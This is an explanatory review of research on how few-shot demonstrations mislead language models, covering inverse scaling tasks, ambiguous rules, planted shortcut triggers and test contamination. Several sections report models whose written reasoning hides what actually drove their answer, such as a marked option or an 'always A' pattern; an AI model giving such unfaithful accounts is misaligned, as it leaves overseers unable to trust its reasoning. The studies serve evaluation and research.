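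OpenAI privately gave the contest's organisers results on five other tasks for two versions of GPT-4, one labelled as trained with RLHF. Both versions got nearly everything right on Repetitive Algebra, which suggests that RLHF wasn't necessary to do well on it.

Both GPT-4 versions also scored below chance on Memo Trap, where the model has to give a famous quote a new ending, and the version without the RLHF label did worse than every GPT-3 model. GPT-4 was no longer misled by the demonstrations in the other two tasks, but it still repeated memorised text.

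### A model that reasoned and was still misled

GPT-4 and most later models have had further training, but a study of GPT-3.5, which had also been trained to follow instructions, suggests that such training isn't enough to explain the recovery. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 the Hindsight Neglect task and had it reason before answering. For comparison, they used a prompt in which the right answers in the demonstrations didn't match the results of the bets.

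GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer 34 percentage points more often with the misleading demonstrations than with the comparison prompt. The researchers also read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed one of the biases they studied. None of the Hindsight Neglect responses mentioned the pattern, so someone reading only the reasoning wouldn't have learned what influenced the answer.

This experiment also helps answer the earlier question of whether the prompt or training teaches models to judge bets by their results. GPT-3.5's answers changed with the demonstrations, so a habit learned in training can't be the only cause of its errors.

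However, some of the 34 points may come from the comparison prompt pushing the model towards the right answer. If the answer never matches the result in its demonstrations, that prompt fits its own rule, "Y if the person lost", which happens to give the right answer on the query. An even mix of demonstrations would avoid this.

Chua and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning whether or not the user suggested an answer. This training wasn't designed for bets, but it reduced the effect on Hindsight Neglect from 34 points to 25. In control models given the same amount of ordinary further training, the effect was 33 points, so the kind of training mattered.

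PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model scored 90.8% when shown a worked solution, while GPT-3.5 was still misled even when it reasoned. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that PaLM gained a good deal from seeing which calculation to do, beyond what it gained from writing out steps.

### Reasoning models of 2025

By 2025, the original tasks had become easy for leading models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. They varied the length of reasoning by changing the reasoning budget and, for some models, adding instructions such as "think harder". They also ran nine of the contest's tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3.

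On Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, accuracy hardly changed with the length of the reasoning, and most of the models were nearly perfect. Claude was also tested with extended reasoning switched off, so it doesn't seem to need long reasoning to avoid the failure, although a model can still write some working in its visible answer.

These results can't show whether the failure changes with model size, because the experiment varied how long each model reasoned, not how large it was. The scores were also too close to perfect to reveal a difference.

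Gema and colleagues also built new tasks, and in one of them demonstrations helped the model instead of misleading it. The model had to predict a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. In the real data, study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without demonstrations, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered immediately, but the longer it reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress, and the worse its predictions became.

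The researchers then added 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt. Every model's predictions improved, and Claude Opus 4 went back to relying mainly on study time. In their reasoning, the models looked for the most similar students in the prompt and started from those students' grades. Most models' predictions no longer got worse with longer reasoning, but those of OpenAI's o3-mini still did.

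Gema and colleagues picked students at random, so their prompts reflected the real relationship on average, though some may have contained accidental patterns. With only eight students, a detail unrelated to grades will typically show a correlation of about 0.38 with them, positive or negative (1/√7). In Hindsight Neglect, by contrast, the bets were chosen so that the accidental pattern held every time. Correct examples can remove a model's mistaken assumption or give it a new one, depending on which ones are chosen.

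### Separating the possible causes

Size, further training, reasoning before the answer and earlier exposure to the test items could each explain the better scores. The results on Hindsight Neglect compare as follows:

| Model and result | Size | Instruction-tuned | Reasoned first | Could have trained on the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 88.3% | 540 billion | No | No | No |
| PaLM, 97.1% | 540 billion | No | Yes, after a worked solution | No |
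| GPT-3.5, still misled | Undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| GPT-4, 100% | Undisclosed | Unclear | Not stated | Possibly |
| Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, mostly near-perfect | Undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PaLM is the best evidence that size alone can produce a recovery. It was a base model, and in the run that scored 88.3% it answered without any reasoning. Google published it in April 2022, before the contest opened that June, so it can't have learned from the winning entries. But all this evidence comes from one model family, with only one model at the largest size.

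The models of 2025 can't be compared by size because their developers don't publish how large they are. *On the Limits of Scale*, a 2026 study of models that handle both images and text, left out proprietary models for this reason. Among the open models it tested, a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family in a minority of comparisons. Some of these reversals remained when both models reasoned step by step. The study didn't test misleading demonstrations, but it shows that inverse scaling in general hadn't disappeared.

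### Have newer models seen the test?

McKenzie and colleagues put the winning datasets online, with the answers. In their paper, they also print an example of each task and explain the trick. Developers collect training text from the internet, so the training data of a 2025 model could easily include both. This is probably less of a problem for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, only months after the contest.

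All the Hindsight Neglect items have the same format, and the right answer is always the opposite of what the bet's result suggests. A model could therefore get all 315 right by learning only to use expected value in questions like this, without memorising the answers. It might still be just as easily misled by another set of examples with an unfamiliar pattern.

Test material sometimes gets into training data by accident. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, another public collection of tasks, in GPT-4's training data and left that benchmark out of its results. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that models scored higher on public maths tests than on equivalent private questions.

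*The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a more specific warning sign from AIME, an American school maths competition. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models, on a low reasoning setting, correctly answered two 2025 problems using about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The paper treats this as a sign that the model may have recalled the 2025 answers, not as proof. The same check would be less useful on Hindsight Neglect, because a model can answer Y or N in one token whether or not it remembers the item.

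Gema and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes answer a familiar problem instead of the one they were given. They wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. One began like the birthday problem, with a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, but the actual question was how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1 often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. This kind of recognition would help on Hindsight Neglect, because the familiar solution is the right one there.

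*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested a different misleading pattern. Every demonstration had a black square beside the correct answer, and the query had one beside an option that might be wrong. The researchers also tried a white square, because newer models might have read about the black-square test. In one of the published examples, Google's Gemini worked out that the answer was (A) but chose the marked option to follow the format of the examples. Evidently, a reasoning model can succeed on two old tasks and still be misled by other sets of examples.

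Nobody appears to have published results for new versions of Hindsight Neglect or Repetitive Algebra on models released in 2026. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still illustrates both tasks with the graph from McKenzie and colleagues' 2023 paper.

A useful new version of Hindsight Neglect would keep its structure but replace the bets with, for example, farmers choosing crops before they know the weather. It could also include prompts in which some demonstrations label a bad bet that won as a good decision. Only judging decisions by their results would fit those prompts, so a model that still answered by expected value would be ignoring the examples, perhaps because it remembered the original test. Running both tests on several sizes of one openly released model family would show whether the recovery in PaLM holds for newer models.

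## When two rules fit the examples, which one does a model follow?

In Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets, one rule is right and the other is wrong, and models may already have learned the wrong one from human writing. Si and colleagues instead wrote prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well, treated either rule as something a user might want, and measured which one the model followed.

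### Measuring a preference

The experiment with film and restaurant reviews, where h₁ is sentiment and h₂ is topic, went like this:

1. Fill the prompt with 16 reviews that fit both rules, eight for each label, in random order.
2. Test the model on 1,200 reviews on which the features disagree. Half are positive restaurant reviews and half are negative film reviews.
3. For each feature, count how often the model's answer matches it. Divided by 1,200, this is the h-accuracy for that feature.

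The two h-accuracies always add up to 100%. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results. They also corrected for any general tendency of the model to favor 0 or 1.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, followed the sentiment rule on 92.4% of the 1,200 reviews (about 1,109) and the topic rule on 7.6% (about 91).

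A score near 50% could mean that the model follows each feature half the time, guesses, or gives every review the same label.

### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 and the base model davinci on four tasks. In each, h₁ was the feature the dataset's creators had labelled, and h₂ was another feature of the text. The table gives the h-accuracy for h₁, so a value below 50% means the model followed h₂ more often than h₁.

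| Usual task | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Average of several | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Average of several | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Average of several | 38.2% | 73.4% |

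Both models almost always chose sentiment over punctuation or length. The base model was split almost evenly between sentiment and topic.

On toxicity, neither model had a clear preference on average, but davinci followed capital letters on 67.6% of the items where capitals were the rival feature.

The two models differed most on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. On the inference task, which is to judge whether one sentence implies another, davinci leaned towards surface features. Its answers followed whether all the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first on 69.5% of the relevant items, and the kind of source the sentences came from on 88.5%. Text-davinci-002 leaned towards the intended task on both inference and question answering. Si and colleagues suggest that its further training may have included similar tasks.

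Some of davinci's apparent preference for surface features could be a lack of skill at inference. A model that can't tell whether one sentence implies another can't follow a rule based on implication. If it can recognise a government document, it will probably rely on that instead.

### Trying to change the choice

The researchers then tried four ways of telling the models which feature they wanted:

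- **Label words.** They replaced 1 and 0 with words related to the feature, such as "movie" and "other". For some features they also put a short question before the label, such as "Source?"
- **An instruction.** They described the task at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanations.** After each demonstration they added a sentence such as "The review ends with a period", followed by the answer.
- **Examples that settle the question.** They replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with ones on which the two features disagreed, labelled according to the feature they wanted.

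The next table shows the average h-accuracy for the wanted feature with the original prompt, then the change in percentage points from each method. The columns for the usual task leave out sentiment because the models already followed it.

| Method | Usual task, davinci | Usual task, text-davinci-002 | Rival feature, davinci | Rival feature, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
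| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Examples that settle the question | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Nearly all the methods helped, though instructions did little for the base model. But the methods were far from reliable. Even the largest gain, from explanations, brought text-davinci-002 to only 64.3% on the rival features, so it still followed the usual task more than a third of the time.

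The methods generally worked least well when a model strongly preferred the other rule. The clearest case was sentiment against punctuation. When all 16 demonstrations fit the punctuation rule and eight contradicted the sentiment rule, text-davinci-002 still followed the sentiment rule on 98.0% of the test reviews. Label words barely helped either, and explanations brought it to about an even split between the two rules.

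A strong initial belief in the sentiment rule would not easily explain this result in a reasonable learner. If a learner assumes that one label in ten is wrong, each example that contradicts the sentiment rule makes the punctuation rule nine times more likely relative to it, and eight such examples make it 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more likely. Either the model gave the examples much less weight than such a learner would, or it never properly picked up on punctuation as a possible rule.

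The results for topic support the second explanation. Text-davinci-002 also started with a strong preference for sentiment over topic, but eight examples that only the topic rule fit were enough to make it go by topic 99.3% of the time. An instruction did almost as well, at 98.9%. So a strong preference is easy to overturn if the model can easily recognise the other feature. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as word overlap between two sentences, are hard for models to recognise.

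Label words sometimes worked better than examples that fit only the wanted rule. In one question-answering experiment, the wanted feature was whether the question used a form of "be" or a form of "do". Text-davinci-002 followed that feature 31.1% of the time with such examples, and 99.9% of the time when the labels were "be" and "do". A model has to infer the rule by comparing examples, whereas these label words nearly state it, and in this case the model could almost copy the answer from the question.

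Si and colleagues think this fits the idea that in-context learning works partly by recognising a task the model already knows, instead of learning a new rule from the inputs and labels. Label words help with recognition only if they mean something useful to the model. When the intended rule on the inference task was to label by which sentence was longer, label words lowered text-davinci-002's h-accuracy from 27.3% to 22.8%, whereas examples that fit only that rule raised it to 40.1%.

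### Does size change the preference?

This experiment can't show whether larger models are more easily misled. Davinci and text-davinci-002 differ mainly in their training, and Si and colleagues left out smaller models because they often did no better than chance on tasks such as inference. Both models are also long out of date.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested several sizes of GPT-3 on a related problem, labelling sentences in which either of two features could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The model labelled up to 20 sentences in a row and received the correct answer after each one.

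Here the examples eventually show which feature matters. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has a one in two chance of ruling one of them out. After ten sentences, the chance that both still fit is 1 in 512. The test therefore measures how well a model uses evidence against the wrong rule, more than which rule it prefers without such evidence.

Among the base models, the second-largest, curie, consistently did better than the largest, davinci. Further training with human feedback reversed this by making curie worse and davinci much better. The best of the large models with this training did better than the human participants, though all the models did much worse than an ideal learner.

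The researchers also trained davinci on 272 prompts of this kind, taken from four of their six tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Training on similar prompts without the ambiguity gave no improvement. A small amount of training on ambiguous prompts can evidently make a large difference to how a model handles them, without changing its size.

A more recent comparison comes from Tong and colleagues, who tested two sizes of Qwen on naming the sport that belonged to a country. They also ran a second task, in which the model had to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. Subtracting the accuracy with ambiguous demonstrations from the accuracy with demonstrations that pointed to one rule gives the cost of ambiguity in percentage points:

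| Task | Demonstrations | 30 billion parameters | 235 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Sport | 4 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Sport | 8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Company | 2 | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| Company | 4 | 17.5 | 22.3 |
| Company | 8 | 17.0 | 19.7 |

The larger model lost more in all six comparisons, as you'd expect if larger models are more easily misled, but I think this is weak evidence.

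The scores varied by several points between runs, and most of the differences are smaller than that. The six comparisons also reuse the same few demonstrations. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model followed a rival rule, since it may not have learned the right one.

On the company task, the larger model did worse than the smaller one with eight ambiguous demonstrations (64.8% against 82.0%). But it also did worse with eight demonstrations that fit only one rule (84.5% against 99.0%), so ambiguity can't be the main reason for the gap.

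### Do models choose the simpler rule?

Models may have these preferences because they favour simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4 with strings of five to seven zeros and ones. The simple rule was to copy the first digit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three particular digits, such as the second, fourth and fifth.

For the string 10011, both rules give 1. For 10101, the first digit is 1 but the majority of the other three is 0. The researchers gave GPT-4 examples on which the rules agreed, then a query on which they disagreed, and repeated this with 50 prompts. GPT-4 tended to copy the first digit.

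As a check, they also used examples that contradicted the simple rule, and GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the complex rule. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 could learn the complex rule when the simple one didn't fit. However, their description implies that the label was the opposite of the first digit in every one of these examples. If so, "flip the first digit" also fits them all and gives the same answer as the complex rule on the query, so GPT-4 may have found another simple rule instead.

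The same paper has stronger evidence from small models that the researchers trained. Some of the training sequences came from a process in which each symbol depended only on the previous one, and others from a process in which it depended on the previous three. The second kind of process can reproduce the first exactly if the two extra symbols have no effect. Even so, when given a sequence of the first kind, the models predicted the next symbol from the previous one alone.

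Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian statistics. For a sequence X of T symbols, drawn from an alphabet of V symbols, the support for a process that looks back s steps is roughly:

log p(X | s) ≈ fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

The last term is a penalty for the number of probabilities that the process specifies. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 for a process that looks back one step and about 154 for one that looks back three. If both fit equally well, the simpler process scores much better. Intuitively, a flexible process could have produced many different sequences, so it gives less probability to the one that appeared.

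This preference depended on training. Models trained only on the more complex kind of sequence didn't switch to the simpler rule when it would have been enough. A model trained on ordinary text might therefore prefer the kinds of rule that were common in that text, which may not be the simplest.

Other experiments suggest that simplicity doesn't fully explain which rule a model follows. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game in which the player sees some numbers and judges which others belong with them. The rule for 16, 8 and 2 might be "powers of two", while the rule for 16, 19 and 23 might be "numbers near 20". People switched flexibly between mathematical rules and similarity, but the models relied more on mathematical rules.

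Word order can also affect which rule a model follows. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested whether models that handle both images and text sort objects by colour or by shape. Their preference differed between pictures and written descriptions. In the descriptions, the models favoured whichever feature came first, so "red square" and "square, red" might lead to different rules.

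### Rules that fit but aren't the intended ones

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* uses coloured-grid puzzles to show how often this happens in reasoning models. The researchers gave 480 puzzle items to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for both a rule and the final grid. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fit every demonstration, or one that didn't fit.

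In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the demonstrations but gave the wrong final grid. It's also much more complicated than the intended rule, so a preference for simplicity, at least by human standards, can't explain it.

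Given the grids as text and access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the items right. Of its 117 wrong answers, about 61 (52.1%) came with a rule that fit the demonstrations but wasn't the intended one. The share was lower for Gemini (25.3%) and Claude (20.8%), whose rules more often failed to fit the demonstrations at all.

Unintended rules were common among the right answers too, at 20.9% for o3, 19.7% for Gemini and 9.5% for Claude. For people, the figure was 3.9% of the rules that the researchers could classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw the puzzles as pictures while the models saw them as numbers, which contain extra patterns that a rule could use.

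More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Without tools, o3's accuracy rose from 68.3% on its low reasoning setting to 77.1% on medium. Combining the published percentages for right and wrong answers shows what happened to its rules:

| o3's rule | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 54% | 55% |
| Unintended, but fits the demonstrations | 21% | 28% |

With more reasoning, o3 found more rules that fit the examples, but almost all of the increase was in unintended ones. These figures come from one attempt at each item. When the researchers ran a smaller set of items three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases. A model's choice between two rules can therefore be partly due to chance.

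In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made it harder to succeed with an unintended rule. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids instead of the usual few. A rule that works by coincidence on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. They also checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations.

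Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the highest overall accuracy, getting 63.5% of the test grids right. But no model got all ten grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles. A single wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong, so some of these failures must be slips in applying the right rule. We therefore can't tell from the gap how often models had settled on an unintended rule.

This study does compare different sizes within the same family, and the larger model did better each time:

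| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4.0% (8 billion) | 10.5% (32 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 32.9% (9 billion) | 63.5% (27 billion) |
| GPT-OSS | 28.1% (20 billion) | 45.4% (120 billion) |

Larger models might be better at finding the intended rule, or just better at drawing the grid once they have found it. Qwen3.5's 9-billion-parameter model also did three times as well as Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model, so differences between generations can outweigh differences in size.

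## Do larger models rely more on planted shortcuts?

Sentiment and topic are natural features of a review, so a model may already be biased toward one of them before it sees the prompt. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting a meaningless feature. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a word or sentence to demonstrations that had a particular label and tested whether models would use it to predict that label. They concluded that larger models are more likely to do so, but their results only partly support this.

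### How the test works

The main experiment used four demonstrations, all with correct labels. With invented reviews, a prompt might look like this:

| Review | Correct label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. This is a shortcut. | Positive |
| Two hours of tedium. | Negative |
| The cast is a delight. This is a shortcut. | Positive |
| A clumsy, joyless script. | Negative |
| Query: The plot makes no sense. This is a shortcut. | Negative |

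The rule "positive if the added sentence is there" fits all four demonstrations but gives the wrong answer on the query. Tang and colleagues added this trigger sentence to test items that should have the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. They also tried a single common word as the trigger (given as "water" in one place in the paper and "movie" in another). They tested two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), one set of product reviews (CR), and one set of social media posts that the model had to label as offensive or not (OLID).

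The added text might have lowered accuracy just by making the prompt confusing. To check, the researchers left the trigger in the demonstrations but removed it from the test items. Accuracy on the reviews changed by less than five points in 35 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, and the exception was a gain of 6.44 points. Putting the trigger only in the test items changed accuracy by less than four points. The large drops therefore occurred only when the trigger was in both places, which suggests that the models had linked it to a label.

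### Did the larger models lose more?

Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four of Meta's OPT. This table shows their results averaged over the three sets of reviews. The last two columns show each drop divided by the model's accuracy above chance (50%).

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop, word (points) | Drop, sentence (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost, word | Share lost, sentence |
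|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1% | 1.0 | 18.3 | 92% | 1,607% |
| GPT2-large | 62.3% | 33.7 | 50.2 | 275% | 409% |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8% | 9.9 | 29.7 | 26% | 79% |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3% | 6.1 | 34.4 | 17% | 98% |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% | 8.8 | 31.0 | 22% | 77% |
| OPT-13B | 93.3% | 20.2 | 33.2 | 47% | 77% |

The paper emphasises that GPT2-base lost an average of 1.04 points with the trigger word, while the larger GPT-2 model lost 33.71. But GPT2-base could barely do the task even without the trigger word, so its small drop doesn't show that it was less susceptible to the shortcut. On SST-2 it scored 50.21% without the trigger word, and the 0.21 points it lost were all of its accuracy above chance.

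A model that can't do the task can still learn a shortcut. With the trigger sentence on CR, GPT2-base's accuracy fell from 52.38% to 9.86%. It couldn't tell good product reviews from bad ones, but it gave the answer the planted sentence suggested about nine times out of ten. Some shares in the table exceed 100% because the model's accuracy fell below chance. When a model starts with almost no accuracy above chance, the share is too unstable to be informative.

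The OPT models make a fairer comparison because they could all do the task. With the trigger word, the drops on SST-2 were 5.75, 0.82, 8.51 and 20.63 points from the smallest model to the largest. With the trigger sentence, the average drop hardly changed with size, and on CR the largest model had the smallest drop, at 34.58 points, compared with 49.76 for the smallest model.

The four datasets and two triggers give eight such series, and none rises at every step. From 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, the drop grew in four series and shrank in four. From 6.7 to 13 billion, it grew in seven. The evidence for a trend within OPT therefore comes almost entirely from the 13-billion-parameter model. Comparing the two families doesn't support a trend either, because GPT2-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, is smaller than every OPT model tested but had a larger average drop than any of them.

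Tang and colleagues report the same trend on a second kind of task, extracting information from a sentence. In one example, the model had to find a film director's name. The demonstrations had a trigger on both sides of that name, but the test items had it around an actor's name instead. The largest OPT model lost less accuracy than the smallest in all four combinations of two extraction tasks and two kinds of trigger. On the director task with a trigger word, the smallest model lost 15.60 points, compared with 6.60 for the largest.

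All six models are small by current standards, and none had been trained to follow instructions. OPT-13B has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3. The experiment shows that planted shortcuts can mislead models of this size, but it gives little reason to expect reliance on shortcuts to increase steadily in much larger models.

### How little it takes

The trigger doesn't have to appear often. In a test with eight demonstrations, putting it in one caused a larger drop than putting it in all four that shared a label. When only one demonstration contains the trigger, it can't explain the other positive labels, so the model must have combined it with some other way of answering.

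The trigger worked best at the end of the text and worst at a random position. Repeating it increased the effect. Writing style could also serve as a trigger, for example if the reviews with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. A real set of examples could easily contain such a pattern if most complaints came from one source and most praise from another.

### When the right answer is always A

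In a multiple-choice prompt, the position of the right answer can be a shortcut. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used demonstrations in which option A was always correct. According to Chua and colleagues, models shown this pattern wrote reasoning that justified A on a new question. The reasoning discussed the subject of the question but didn't mention that every earlier answer had been A.

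Chua and colleagues found that this pattern affected GPT-3.5 too little to be useful in their tests. A black square beside each right answer had a much larger effect. When the query had the square beside a wrong option, GPT-3.5 chose that option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% when nothing in the prompt favoured it. The researchers read 55 of the responses that followed the square, and none mentioned it.

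*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* repeated the test on ten later models. It counted how often a model switched to the marked option, using only questions where that option wasn't its original answer. It then checked how often the reasoning acknowledged the square's influence. These are seven of the models:

| Model | Switched to the marked option | Admitted the influence when it switched |
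|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% |

A harmless change to the prompt made models switch answers only 1% to 4% of the time, so the square did affect all of them. The reasoning models mentioned its influence much more often, but still in fewer than half of cases. They weren't consistently harder to mislead. R1 switched less often than V3, which has the same base model, while the Gemini reasoning model switched more often than its non-reasoning counterpart.

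Again, the models can't be compared by size, because their sizes are undisclosed and their training differs. GPT-3.5's much higher figure isn't directly comparable either, because it comes from a study that used a different mix of questions.

### Did later studies find the same trend?

In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey of this research, Song, Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest this is because larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels, including misleading ones. They distinguish "acquired" shortcuts, which come from the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which the model learned in training. But they combine evidence about both when they discuss model size.

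One of the studies it cites, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), mostly tested shortcuts that models already had. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", but a model that looks only for shared words would say it does. The study also tested two related shortcuts, which are to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it, or any complete clause within it.

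The table shows how often three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 correctly classified the first sentence as not implying the second. The few-shot prompts contained three correct examples from an ordinary dataset, with no planted pattern.

| Shortcut | Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Zero-shot | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Shared words | Few-shot | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
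| Shared words | Few-shot with reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |
| Continuous part | Zero-shot | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| Continuous part | Few-shot | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Continuous part | Few-shot with reasoning | 37.7% | 37.2% | 54.0% |
| Complete clause | Zero-shot | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Complete clause | Few-shot | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Complete clause | Few-shot with reasoning | 42.1% | 32.6% | 38.4% |

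The few-shot results that suggest strong inverse scaling cover only half the test items. On the other half, where the first sentence does imply the second, the largest model scored almost 100% because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Averaging the two halves gives 71%, 73% and 52% for shared words, so the largest model did do worse on that shortcut. For the other two shortcuts, models of every size averaged between 44% and 57%. None of them did those tasks well, and they differed mainly in how often they answered "yes".

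The failure also didn't require a large model. ChatGLM3-6B, which is smaller than all three Llama models, answered "yes" to every item in the same few-shot tests. When the examples included worked reasoning, the largest Llama model did best on two of the three shortcuts.

Yuan and colleagues also found some inverse scaling in Llama 3. Without examples, accuracy on the complete-clause items fell from 40.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.1% at 70 billion. With step-by-step reasoning, the two models scored 68.6% and 71.6%. On the shared-word items, the larger model did better with or without reasoning. GPT-4 got 92.0% of the complete-clause items right in the few-shot test, so a very capable model could largely avoid this shortcut even without writing out its reasoning.

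Demonstrations can also contain a shortcut without any added text. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose the longest available examples of one label and the shortest of the other. Models then did worse on new items whose length didn't match the pattern. The effect showed no consistent trend with size across four OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' results over that range. Tang and colleagues found larger drops in performance in the 13-billion-parameter model, which Schoch and Ji didn't have the computing resources to test.

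*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a more extreme pattern on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. All eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", and the query described something with the other label, such as a dog. The paper doesn't make clear whether every demonstration was labeled correctly. If so, this is much like the prompt in which A is always right. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with a balanced mix of labels.

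Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, measured by the gap between these two scores. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one between the GPT-2 models. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the gap grew from 53 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 69 at 4 billion, while accuracy with the misleading one-label prompt went from 0% to 1%. The gap grew because the larger model did better with the balanced prompt and so had more accuracy to lose.

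*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) shows that newer models can still follow a repeated pattern when the input breaks it. Models were given screenshots in which one of several repeated elements differed from the rest. Some described the difference correctly in their reasoning but gave an answer that followed the pattern. For ChatGPT-5.3, a medium amount of reasoning reduced this error from 93.2% to about 40%. The patterns were inside the screenshots, not in solved examples, so this is only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

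Together, these studies show no general trend with model size. The clearest decline was in Llama 2 on shared words, but that test involved a habit the models already had, and the trend reversed with worked reasoning.

### What reduces the effect

The most direct remedy is to include examples that contradict the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 by taking examples from the same datasets as the test items. The table again shows accuracy on items where the correct answer was "no":

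| Shortcut | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples from the shortcut dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 83.8% | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Continuous part | 58.3% | 23.3% | 56.3% |
| Complete clause | 40.2% | 9.3% | 35.0% |

The new examples undid most of the harm from the ordinary ones, but they did better than no examples only for shared words.

Schoch and Ji trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 200 examples in which length predicted the label. They then gave it 16 demonstrations with the opposite pattern, which offset the resulting bias without further changes to the model's weights.

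The position of a corrective example can greatly affect accuracy. Liu replaced one of the eight same-label demonstrations with one that had the other label. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when the replacement came last and stayed at 0% when it came first. However, that other label was the correct answer to every test item, so a model that copied the most recent label would also have scored 100%. A fair test of this remedy would include items with each label.

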